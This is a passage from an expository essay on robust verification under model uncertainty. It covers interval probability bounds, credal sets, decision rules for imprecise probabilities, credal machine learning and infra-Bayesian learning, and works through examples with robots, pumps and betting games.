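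N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Estimating one transition probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence therefore takes about 26,500 observations. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many, but raising the confidence to 99.9999% while keeping the error at 0.01 takes only about 72,500.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to every probability, so its intervals are wider than necessary for rare events. If the robot at the junction collided in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the inequality gives an interval from 0 to 7.1% at 99% confidence. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) recommends formulas designed for counts of successes and failures. One of these, the Wilson interval, gives 1.1% to 3.6% for the same data.

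Suppose the engineers' data give 0.01 to 0.03 for p, the chance of a collision on one attempt, and 0.20 to 0.40 for q, the chance of a successful crossing. If each interval has at most a 0.5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that either misses is at most 1%. Robust value iteration then finds the worst case within the intervals, as before. The engineers can claim, with at least 99% confidence, that the robot's chance of an eventual collision is at most 13.1%.

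The 13.1% is a bound on how often the robot collides, while the 99% describes how reliably the procedure produces correct intervals. If many teams each collected their own data, about 99% or more of them would get intervals that contain the true values. A team can't tell from its own data whether its intervals do.

Larger models have more intervals that could be wrong, so each interval needs a smaller chance of error. The largest drone model that Bahmani and colleagues tested had 14.9 million transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all their probabilities to within 0.01, with 99% confidence overall, would take about 109,000 observations, only about four times as many as for a single transition. But the engineers would have to collect that many for each action in each state.

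Learning fewer intervals can reduce the amount of data needed. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes models that give each variable its own transition intervals. For a system with one action and four variables, each divided into ten ranges, an ordinary interval model has 100 million transitions, while the factored one has 400,000. By the paper's formula, the factored model needs about 91,000 observations per state instead of 119,000 for the same precision and confidence.

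### What the confidence level assumes

The 99% is valid only if the observations are independent. A thousand attempts on one sunny afternoon share the same weather and traffic, so they contain much less information than a thousand attempts on different days. The system also has to stay the same. If the engineers collect the data in summer and drivers behave differently in winter, the intervals won't describe the junction in winter.

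The model also needs the right states. Suppose drivers lose patience, so the chance of a collision is 2% on the first attempt and 6% on later ones. If half the data come from first attempts, the observed frequency will approach 4%. More data will narrow the interval around 4%, which is wrong for every attempt.

Another difficulty is that a transition may be possible even if it never occurs in the data. Suppose the robot never lost power in 26,500 attempts. At 99% confidence, the probability of a power failure could still be as high as 0.017% per attempt, which would give an 82% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 attempts. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this is why finite data alone can't in general guarantee anything about whether a system will ever reach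 some state. The engineers have to know which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, which can't itself come from the data. If they assume a minimum of 0.001, 4,603 attempts are enough to have a 99% chance of seeing any given transition at least once.

Kueffner and colleagues also found a mistake in a common way of collecting data. Researchers usually sample the system, calculate intervals, solve the resulting model, and collect more data if the answer isn't precise enough. Most earlier methods allowed the full error probability in each round. But ten rounds with a 1% chance of error each can have up to a 10% chance of at least one error, and researchers decide when to stop based on the results. This invalidates the methods' proofs of correctness.

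Confidence sequences solve this problem. They are intervals whose guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once, so the researchers can look at the data after every observation and stop whenever they like. Despite this stronger guarantee, the new tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of the reduction comes from better statistical tests and from concentrating on the observations that most affect the answer.

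### Learning a model of unknown dynamics

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers can't observe every state. They divide the possible states into cells and learn the probability of moving from each cell to another. But the drone may behave differently at different points within a cell, and the data cover only some of those points.

To fill the gaps, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant L (*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, 2025). This means that if two copies of the system start a distance d apart and receive the same command and the same random disturbance, they are at most Ld apart after one step. The method needs no other knowledge of the dynamics or disturbances. Badings, Gracia and colleagues turned the method into free software that works with any simulator that can restart from a chosen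 state (*DARSY*, 2026).

The software draws a box around the endpoint of each sampled step, large enough to contain the endpoint for every other starting point in the cell. It then counts the boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell and the boxes that touch it at all. Suppose 300 of 1,000 boxes lie inside and 500 touch. The true probability of landing in the target cell could be near 30% for some starting points and near 50% for others, and allowing for sampling error widens the interval to about 26% to 54%. More samples would bring the interval closer to 30% to 50%. To narrow it further, the engineers need smaller cells, which means more cells to sample.

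The number of samples grows quickly. One of the paper's examples, a pendulum, has only two variables, but its grid has 40,000 cells and there are three possible commands. Drawing 1,000 samples for each combination of cell and command would take 120 million samples.

Intervals for so many cells can be too loose to prove anything. A cell that none of 1,000 samples reached still gets an upper limit of about 0.5%, and thousands of these small limits can add up to a large possible chance of disaster. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) points out that each box is often larger than a cell, so few boxes lie entirely inside one, and most of the lower limits are zero. The class then contains many models that could never resemble the real system.

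Badings and colleagues deal with this in two ways. First, they use a small batch of samples to find where the system usually goes and a second, independent batch to estimate the probabilities. They count anything outside the usual region as a failure. Second, they limit the total probability of entering a block of neighbouring cells, which rules out many of the unrealistic models. The result is a strategy with a lower bound on its chance of success, at a confidence level the user chooses.

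That bound depends on L, which engineers usually can't determine from the samples alone, because the system might change abruptly between two sampled points. They can sometimes work it out from physics. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use data to estimate a similar constant that limits how sharply the probabilities can vary. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples and d variables, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 512 times as much with six. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't show how large the error is for any particular number of samples.

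When the samples come from a simulator, the intervals cover the simulator, and the engineers still need a reason to think that the real drone behaves like it. The method also works with data from the real system, but flying a drone takes longer than simulating one.

### When every model may be wrong

Economists face this problem with far less data and no way to repeat the experiment. Since the late 1990s, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent have addressed it by adapting ideas from robust control. Their decision-maker has one reference model but suspects that it is slightly wrong in unknown ways. The decision-maker considers every model in a ball around the reference model, rather than a list of possible errors, and chooses the action whose worst outcome across those models is best.

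Relative entropy measures how far a model q is from the reference model p:

R(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), summed over the outcomes x.

The distance between two models is zero if they are identical, and it grows as data make them easier to tell apart. In the reference model, M2, 6.3% of the robot's trips end in a collision. A ball of radius 0.01 around M2 contains models with a collision risk of up to 9.9%, and a ball of radius 0.02 contains models with a risk of up to 11.6%. So whether every model in the ball meets the 10% requirement depends on the radius.

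Hansen and Sargent also use a version without a sharp boundary. It allows any model and selects the one with the highest expected loss after subtracting θ times its relative entropy. If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and θ is 2, the selected model has a collision risk of 9.9%. A larger θ means more trust in the reference model.

To choose the size of the ball, they ask how hard it would be to tell the worst model from the reference model. Imagine a statistician who sees a record of trips and picks whichever of the two models makes that record more likely. If the statistician would often pick the wrong one, the data can't rule out the worst model, and the decision-maker should take it seriously. Economists often include models for which the chance of error is at least 10% or 20%. Here is how that works for M2 and a model with a risk of exactly 10%:

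| Trips recorded | Chance of picking the wrong model | Requirement met, 10% standard? | Requirement met, 20% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | No | No |
| 300 | 12% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | Under 2% | Yes | Yes |

With 300 trips, whether the robot passes depends on which standard the engineers choose, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. Decision theorists often treat θ as a matter of taste instead, like an investor's attitude to risk. On that view, two people with the same data can reasonably choose balls of different sizes. This seems acceptable when investors risk their own money, but harder to defend when a regulator has to decide whether a robot may use a public road.

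The shape of the ball also matters. If the reference model gives an event zero probability, any model that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away. M2 has no power failures, so no ball around it, however large, includes a model in which the robot can lose power halfway across.

A single reference model also poorly describes the usual situation, in which scientists have several serious theories and suspect that all of them are wrong. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, which first appeared in 2020, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed a way to separate uncertainty about which theory is right from the suspicion that none is. The decision-maker lists the structured models, which are those supported by a theory. Nature may choose any listed model without penalty, or an unlisted model with a penalty that depends on its distance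 from the nearest listed one.

If the engineers list M1, M2 and M3, the highest risk on the list is 7.0%, from M3. With θ at 2, the worst case moves from M3 to an unlisted model with a risk of 11.0%. If the engineers were certain that one of the three was right, they could make the penalty infinite, and the worst case would be 7.0% again. If they listed only M2, the proposal would reduce to Hansen and Sargent's rule. The proposal lets people express how much they fear that the whole list is wrong, but they still have to choose θ.

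### Watching for broken assumptions

Engineers can also keep testing the class once the system is in use. Smith and Doyle proposed repeating their calculation to find the smallest errors that would explain the latest measurements. For the pump, the smallest error might be 5% in January, 12% in March and 18% in May, which would suggest that the pump is wearing out and will soon leave the class. A sudden jump would suggest that a part has failed.

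Some assumptions are about the system's surroundings. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. The car has to detect when visibility or sensor quality falls outside those conditions and determine how that affects safe driving.

A monitor can only detect problems that affect its measurements. A pump that vibrates dangerously in response to fast commands will look normal to a monitor as long as the commands are slow. The measurements can even improve while the danger grows. In the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues with a constant disturbance, the adaptive controller's measured error kept shrinking until the loop became unstable. Monitoring the controller's gain could have given several minutes' warning, but only if the engineers already knew at which gain the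 loop would fail.

Sometimes the evidence that the real system is outside the class is the harm itself. Suppose the guarantee assumes that p is at most 0.03, but roadworks raise it to 0.06. A monitor that counts collisions, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, needs about 550 attempts for a 90% chance of detecting the change. By then the robot will have had about 33 collisions. Counting near misses would be faster and safer, but it requires another assumption about how near misses relate to collisions.

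Fast failures leave little time to react. Suppose the water in a tank starts to swing by 1 cm and the swing doubles every second, so that the tank overflows after about five seconds. If the monitor can't distinguish the swing from noise until it reaches 4 cm, only about three seconds remain, which is too little time for a shut-off valve that takes four seconds to close.

The system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A robot waiting at the kerb can stay there, but one halfway across the road can't safely stop, and neither can a drone in the air.

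## What follows when uncertainty is a set of probability distributions?

Intervals, entropy balls and lists of probabilistic models all give a set of probability distributions instead of one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set when it represents a single state of belief. He also argued that it should be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. In 1991, Peter Walley built a theory of statistics on sets like these.

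Here is an example from the lecture slides *Introduction to imprecise probabilities* by Quaeghebeur (2024). A cheap blood test can't tell group A from group B. Among eight people, it finds five with A or B, one with AB and two with O. A doctor has to choose between two treatments whose effectiveness depends on the blood group:

| | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
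| Treatment 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Suppose the eight people represent the population exactly. Then the share a of people with group A could be anything from 0 to 5/8. Each value of a gives one distribution, and these distributions form a credal set. The expected effectiveness is 0.4875 − 0.1a for treatment 1 and 0.425 + 0.1a for treatment 2, so both range from 42.5% to 48.75%.

The lower expectation of a quantity f is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it:

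E̲(f) = min over p in the set of Σ p(x)f(x).

The lower expectation of a gamble f is its smallest expected value across the set of distributions, and the upper expectation is the largest. Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the most that someone with these beliefs would pay for f, and the upper expectation as the least they would sell it for. At prices in between, they can decline to trade. Someone with a single probability distribution has only one fair price, so at least one side of every bet is acceptable to them.

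The lower expectation of a sum can be greater than the sum of the lower expectations, whereas ordinary expectations always add exactly. Both treatments have a lower expectation of 42.5%, but if the doctor gives each treatment to a random half of the patients, the average effectiveness is 45.6% whatever a is, because the worst case for one treatment is the best case for the other. De Cooman, in *Imprecise probabilities*, lists the general rule, called super-additivity, that E̲(f + g) is never less than E̲(f) + E̲(g).

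### Why not put a probability on each model?

A Bayesian would put a probability on each value of a and average over them. If every value is equally likely, both treatments have an expected effectiveness of 45.6%. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi argued that a precise probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence is poor.

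Treating all values as equally likely is still arbitrary. Suppose you know only that a car takes between one and two minutes to drive a kilometre. The probability that it takes less than 1.5 minutes is 1/2 if all times are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are.

A single probability can also hide how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has tossed. A Bayesian may give both a 1/2 chance of heads. Bayesians reply that the difference appears after another toss, which should change their opinion of the untested coin much more. That is true, but it gives them no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now, as many people do.

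The main safety concern is that averaging can hide a model in which the risk is very high. Suppose the engineers add a fourth model of the robot at the junction, in which low sun blinds its camera and 60% of trips end in a collision. If they give this model a probability of 4% and M1, M2 and M3 32% each, the average risk is 8.2%, which meets the 10% requirement. If they give it 10% and the others 30% each, the average is 11.4%, which does not. Whether the robot passes therefore depends on the fourth model's probability, for which the engineers may have no evidence.

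Even if 4% is right, the average is misleading for a fleet. A thousand robots of the same design won't balance one another out, because the fourth model, if true, applies to all of them.

The upper expectation over the four models is 60%, so nobody can overlook the disaster. But it would still be 60% even if the fourth model were absurd. A Bayesian can report the 4% chance of disaster alongside the average, which is more informative if the engineers have good grounds for the 4%.

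### When a few models cover all their mixtures

For one kind of class, checking a few models is a proof. Let r be a mixture of two distributions p and q, so that r = λp + (1 − λ)q for some λ between 0 and 1. Expectations are linear, so

E_r(f) = λE_p(f) + (1 − λ)E_q(f).

If neither p nor q gives f an expected value above some limit, their mixture r can't either. The same holds for mixtures of any number of distributions, which together make up the convex hull. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, state the result for probabilities: a finite set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper probabilities. It is therefore enough to check the extreme points, the distributions that aren't mixtures of others in the set, as *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) also explains.

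M1, M2 and M3 each give a collision risk of at most 7.0%, so every mixture of them does too. A Bayesian who is sure that one of the three is right will therefore calculate a risk of at most 7.0%, whatever probabilities they assign to the models.

However, a mixture differs from an intermediate model. In a mixture of M1 and M3, one of the two models is chosen at random, and the robot follows it on every attempt. A robot with M3's p and M1's q is not a mixture, and its risk is 13.0%.

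A model whose parameter lies halfway between those of two others can break a bound that both satisfy. Suppose two experts agree that two pumps fail independently. One thinks each pump fails with probability 1/3, and the other thinks 2/3. Both conclude that exactly one pump fails with probability 4/9, and every mixture of their distributions gives the same probability. But if each pump fails independently with probability 1/2, exactly one fails with probability 1/2, which is above 4/9.

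The example also shows a difficulty with Levi's demand for convexity. In an equal mixture of the two experts' distributions, both pumps fail with probability 5/18, whereas independent pumps with the same individual risks would both fail with probability 1/4. The pumps are therefore dependent under the mixture, although both experts were sure that they are independent. Adding mixtures to a set doesn't change its lower and upper expectations, but it can add distributions that everyone rejects.

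Properties that aren't linear may also fail for a mixture even when they hold for each model in it. Suppose one model predicts that the water in a tank will be exactly 1 metre deep, and another predicts exactly 3 metres. The variance is zero in both models, but 1 in an equal mixture of them. A limit on the average squared distance from a fixed target would still hold, because that average is an expectation. For a target of 2 metres, it is 1 in both models and in every mixture of them.

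Some credal sets have infinitely many extreme points, but the worst one is easy to find. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, wanted performance guarantees for learned controllers that don't depend on one exact distribution of starting conditions. They used the set of all distributions

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is known and Q can be anything. The worst Q puts all its probability on failure. If 2% of starts fail under P and α is 5%, the upper probability of failure is 0.95 × 2% + 5%, or 6.9%.

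### Learning less by learning more

New information can widen a credal set, which is called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, X, and separately tosses another coin, Y, whose chance b of landing heads is completely unknown. You see neither result, but you learn that the coins match.

Both coins land heads with probability b/2 and tails with probability (1 − b)/2, so they match with probability 1/2 whatever b is. Therefore

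P(X is heads | the coins match) = (b/2)/(1/2) = b.

Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that X is heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1. If you learn instead that the coins don't match, the probability becomes 1 − b, which could also be anything from 0 to 1.

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that this shows a flaw in the theory. The news seems irrelevant to X, and if you know that your probability for X will become the whole range from 0 to 1 whatever you hear, it seems you should adopt that range now.

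Defenders of credal sets reply that the news is relevant unless b is exactly 1/2. If Y almost always lands heads, a match is strong evidence that X did too. They also deny that you end up with the same beliefs whether or not the coins match. For each value of b, the probability of heads is b after a match and 1 − b after a mismatch, and these average to 1/2, as they should. The two ranges look identical only because they leave out this link between the two probabilities. I find no equally simple reply to the practical problem dilation causes, which depends on how people make decisions.

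### Choosing an action

When the best action depends on which distribution in a credal set is used, people need a rule for choosing. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed choosing the action with the highest worst-case expected utility, meaning its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Robust value iteration follows the same principle.

The worst-case rule accounts for choices that no single distribution can explain. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow",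 so the rule recommends both choices.

To compare it with other rules, suppose the doctor can also use a third treatment, which is 44% effective for every blood group:

| Rule | Which actions it allows | Treatments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | Those with the highest lower expectation | 3 |
| E-admissibility (Levi) | Those that are best under some distribution in the set | 1 and 2 |
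| Maximality (Walley) | Those that no other action beats under every distribution | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Minimax (Abraham Wald) | Those with the best worst outcome, ignoring probabilities | 3 |

The worst-case rule selects treatment 3 even though, for every value of a, treatment 1 or 2 has an expected effectiveness of at least 45.6%, because the doctor doesn't know which one does. If the doctor can split the patients between treatments 1 and 2, all four rules reject treatment 3. Levi's and Walley's rules often allow several actions and don't provide a way to choose between them. The worst-case rule usually picks one action, with a guaranteed expected value that is useful in a safety argument.

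### Changing plans

Decisions made one after another cause more trouble. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both, and so gives up the certain gain of 5 from taking both.

Looking ahead solves this problem. Once you have accepted A, you would also accept B under the worst-case rule, because A alone could lose 10 and the two together always win 5. So if you know that B is coming, you should accept A.

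Dilation remains a problem even if you foresee it. Suppose a bet costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the fair coin X landed heads. Before you hear whether X and Y match, the expected gain is exactly 0.10, so you plan to accept. Whichever answer you hear, the lowest expected gain is then −0.40, so you refuse. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to 0.10 to avoid hearing the answer. For someone with a single probability distribution, free information never makes the expected result worse.

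De Cooman gives the general inequality behind this. Taking the worst case after each possible piece of news, and then over the news, never gives a higher value than taking the worst case once for the whole plan. Here the first value is −0.40 and the second is 0.10.

One remedy is to make a plan and keep to it, even when the worst-case rule would later recommend something else. Another is to make the set rectangular, by letting b take one value if the coins match and another if they don't. Your choices are then consistent, but only because the probability that X is heads ranges from 0 to 1 from the start. You have bought consistency by giving up the knowledge that X is fair. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of distributions, changes the rule for updating the set instead.)

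### Sets that are too wide

A very wide credal set supports almost no conclusions, and evidence may not narrow it. Suppose a machine is either safe or faulty, and the test results are ten times as likely if it is safe. Each distribution's odds that the machine is safe then rise by a factor of ten. Here is what happens to different starting ranges:

| Probability of "safe" at the start | After evidence of 10 to 1 | After evidence of 10,000 to 1 |
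|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 71% to 98% | Above 99.9% |
| 1% to 99% | 9% to 99.9% | Above 99% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last range never narrows, because it includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and some of them stay low after any amount of evidence. Walley thought this was a reasonable result for complete ignorance, and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range. That range does narrow with evidence, but someone who rejected a single probability as arbitrary now has to choose two limits, and the choice between 1% and 0.01% can matter a lot when evidence is scarce.

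Another proposal is to discard the distributions that predicted the evidence much worse than the best one. If we keep only those that made the 10,000-to-1 evidence at least 5% as likely as the best one did, even the full range narrows to between 99.8% and 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an unfinished theory of belief, but machine learning researchers already use a similar idea.

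### Credal sets in machine learning

In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) start with one trained classifier. They raise and lower its score for each label as far as they can without letting the likelihood of the training data fall below a chosen fraction of its original value. This gives an interval for the probability of each label.

They then measured how often the resulting credal set contained the true distribution, and how wide its intervals were. They used photographs that many people had labelled, and treated the distribution of those labels as the truth. If some people saw a cat and others a dog, for example, the set should contain that split. Sets with wider intervals contained the true distribution more often, and on these photographs the method offered a better trade-off between coverage and width than three of its rivals. It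 was slightly worse than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, but ensembles can require training ten models. Few engineers can test coverage this directly, because they rarely have so many independent judgements of each case.

A set of probability distributions can carry information that their average loses. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared two ways to build such a set, called a credal set, from the same ensemble. Both gave the same average prediction and the same accuracy, but one set was consistently better for detecting unfamiliar images.

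Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, tested whether credal sets lead to safer decisions. In their simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells of a grid. About 27% of drives along this route end in a crash, but its expected reward is still higher than that of the safe detour. The software learns how dangerous each cell is from a fixed set of records, which may contain only a few crossings of the hazardous cells.

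They compared three planners. One maximized expected reward using the observed crash rates and always took the short route. The second used the same rates but minimized the average loss over the worst outcomes. It took the short route when the records contained no crashes, because it then estimated the risk as zero. The third also focused on the worst outcomes but used a credal set of crash rates, and it never crashed.

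A small number of records can make a dangerous cell look safe. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash on about 10% of crossings, so ten recorded crossings of a cell will include no crash 35% of the time. After ten such crash-free crossings, a credal set that keeps every crash rate that makes the records at least 5% as likely as the best-fitting rate does would still allow a rate of up to 26%.

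## What do infra-Bayesian world models add?

The driving software learned its crash rates from a fixed set of records. An agent that learns while it acts also has to work out which credal set describes its world and revise its plans as observations come in. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, is a theory of how to do both. Its main aim is to prove that an agent will do well even if it can't describe its world exactly.

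### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict best. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is on the list. A classical theorem guarantees that the learner's predictions will come to match what happens, but only if this assumption holds and the true environment's starting probability is above zero.

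*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner that thinks it is watching a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it expects heads next with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2. That misses the pattern, but it is the best description on the learner's list. Now suppose that each run is twice as long as the one before, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on:

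| Flips so far | Heads so far | Learner's probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 67% | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 35% | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 67% | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 34% | 64 heads |

At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. It favours the wrong side for the first 11 flips of the 32-flip run and the first 341 flips of the 1,024-flip run, so more data doesn't help.

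Adding the doubling pattern to the list would fix this example. But a learner has to do calculations with its hypotheses, so none of them can need more computing power than the learner has. The real world contains the learner and much else that is complicated, so no hypothesis the learner can use describes it completely. An agent also can't predict itself perfectly, because it could then do the opposite of what it predicted. This limit, called irreflexivity, matters when agents model one another. If Omega can predict Bob perfectly, Bob can't predict Omega perfectly, because he would then have a perfect model of himself.

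One reader objected that a learner can sometimes recognize a process without being able to simulate it. For example, a machine might take a network of points and report either the size of the largest group in which every point is connected to every other, or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both sizes are hard to calculate in general. But a learner that shows the machine ten fully connected points will get the answer 10 or 1, and will then know which size the machine reports. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that included an exact description of the universe.

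Success on the listed hypotheses also doesn't carry over to other environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes a learner with one good action and one bad one. It takes the bad action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good one when the pattern breaks. Its hypotheses all treat the observations as independent random draws. If the observations come from a fair coin, the alternation soon breaks, and the learner takes the bad action only twice on average. It is an excellent learner by the usual standard, but it takes the bad action forever in an environment where the observations always alternate.

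### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel address this problem by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make those bits zero with certainty. The other bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce.

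A Bayesian could average over this set, but the average would make definite predictions about the other bits, and the learner would have to be able to calculate them. Kosoy complains that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis h gives a credal set h(π) for each policy π. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability ζ(h) and picks the policy with the highest value of

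Σ ζ(h) × (lowest expected reward under any distribution in h(π)), summed over the hypotheses.

The agent therefore weighs the hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian would, and assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open. If every credal set contains just one distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian decision-making.

### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to show the difference. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega chooses one question to ask, and the other player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the bets.

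Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 per round, so he bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His true expected result is

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Building suspicion of Omega into his probability distribution wouldn't help Bob. If he thinks that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, he will bet on no, and Omega will foresee this and look for a question whose answer is yes. As long as Bob uses a single distribution and assumes that his bets don't affect the answers, one side of every question will seem to have at least an even chance, so betting will always look profitable. He can avoid this by dropping the assumption, but then he has to believe that his bets change the facts.

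Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all distributions in which the answers are equally likely, with every rule Omega might follow in choosing between the questions included. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution under which she expects to lose 0.475. Declining gives her zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

This conclusion depends on Omega's ability to predict Ingrid's bets. If she could toss a fair coin that Omega couldn't foresee, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain 0.05 per round. The theory doesn't assume she has such a coin. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, treats a random number generator as part of the environment, so it could be biased, missing or readable by an opponent.

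### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way for Ingrid to learn from an observation is to update each distribution in the set separately and then apply the worst-case rule again. Diffractor and Vanessa show why this fails. An agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. It has no probabilities for the environments:

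| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two plans. Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying what the coin shows has an expected reward of 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Under the worst-case rule, the agent therefore always says "tails".

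Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so updating each one separately leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

The agent has forgotten what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails, which contributed 0.5 to the plan's expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it adds these amounts back, and halves the rewards after heads because heads had a probability of 1/2, the worst cases are

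- for "heads", the lower of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.25 + 0, which is 0.25, and
- for "tails", the lower of 0.5 + 0 and 0.25 + 0.5, which is 0.5.

So it says "tails", as planned.

An infradistribution is a generalized credal set that keeps this extra information. In simplified form, it is a set of pairs (m, b). Here m is like a probability distribution, but its probabilities needn't add up to 1, and b is a constant. The total of m records how likely the observations so far were, and b records the expected reward from cases that didn't happen. The value of a reward f is

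the minimum, over all pairs (m, b) in the set, of Σ m(x)f(x) + b.

If every m adds up to 1 and every b is zero, this is just the lower expectation of a credal set.

The new rule also fixes the problem with the earlier bet on the fair coin X, where the agent would have paid not to hear whether X matched a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the agent plans to accept the bet if the coins don't match, and then learns that they do. Under the new rule, accepting is worth 0.10 and refusing is worth −0.20, so the agent accepts and has no reason to avoid the news. However, unlike ordinary Bayesian beliefs, its updated beliefs depend on the rewards and on what it would have done in cases that never occurred.

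The worst-case rule also lets the agent deal with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega puts a million dollars in the first of two boxes if it predicts that you will take only that box. The second box always holds $1,000. Kosoy's agent has no hypothesis about how Omega makes its predictions, but it pretends that a wrong prediction would bring infinite reward. A wrong prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right and takes only the first box. This doesn't work for every such puzzle. In one version, the first box is transparent, and Omega fills it only if it predicts that you would leave the second box after seeing the first one full. Omega can then leave the first box empty, and you never test its prediction.

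### Robust bandits

Proving how well an agent learns is easier in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses from the same options, called arms, and no choice affects later rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a credal set instead.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call these problems robust bandits and describe them as a game. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from a list that the learner knows, without revealing which one it is. Then, in each round:

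1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

The value of a hypothesis, V, is the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees if the hypothesis is true. Regret over T rounds is

T × V* − the learner's expected total reward,

where V* is the value of h*.

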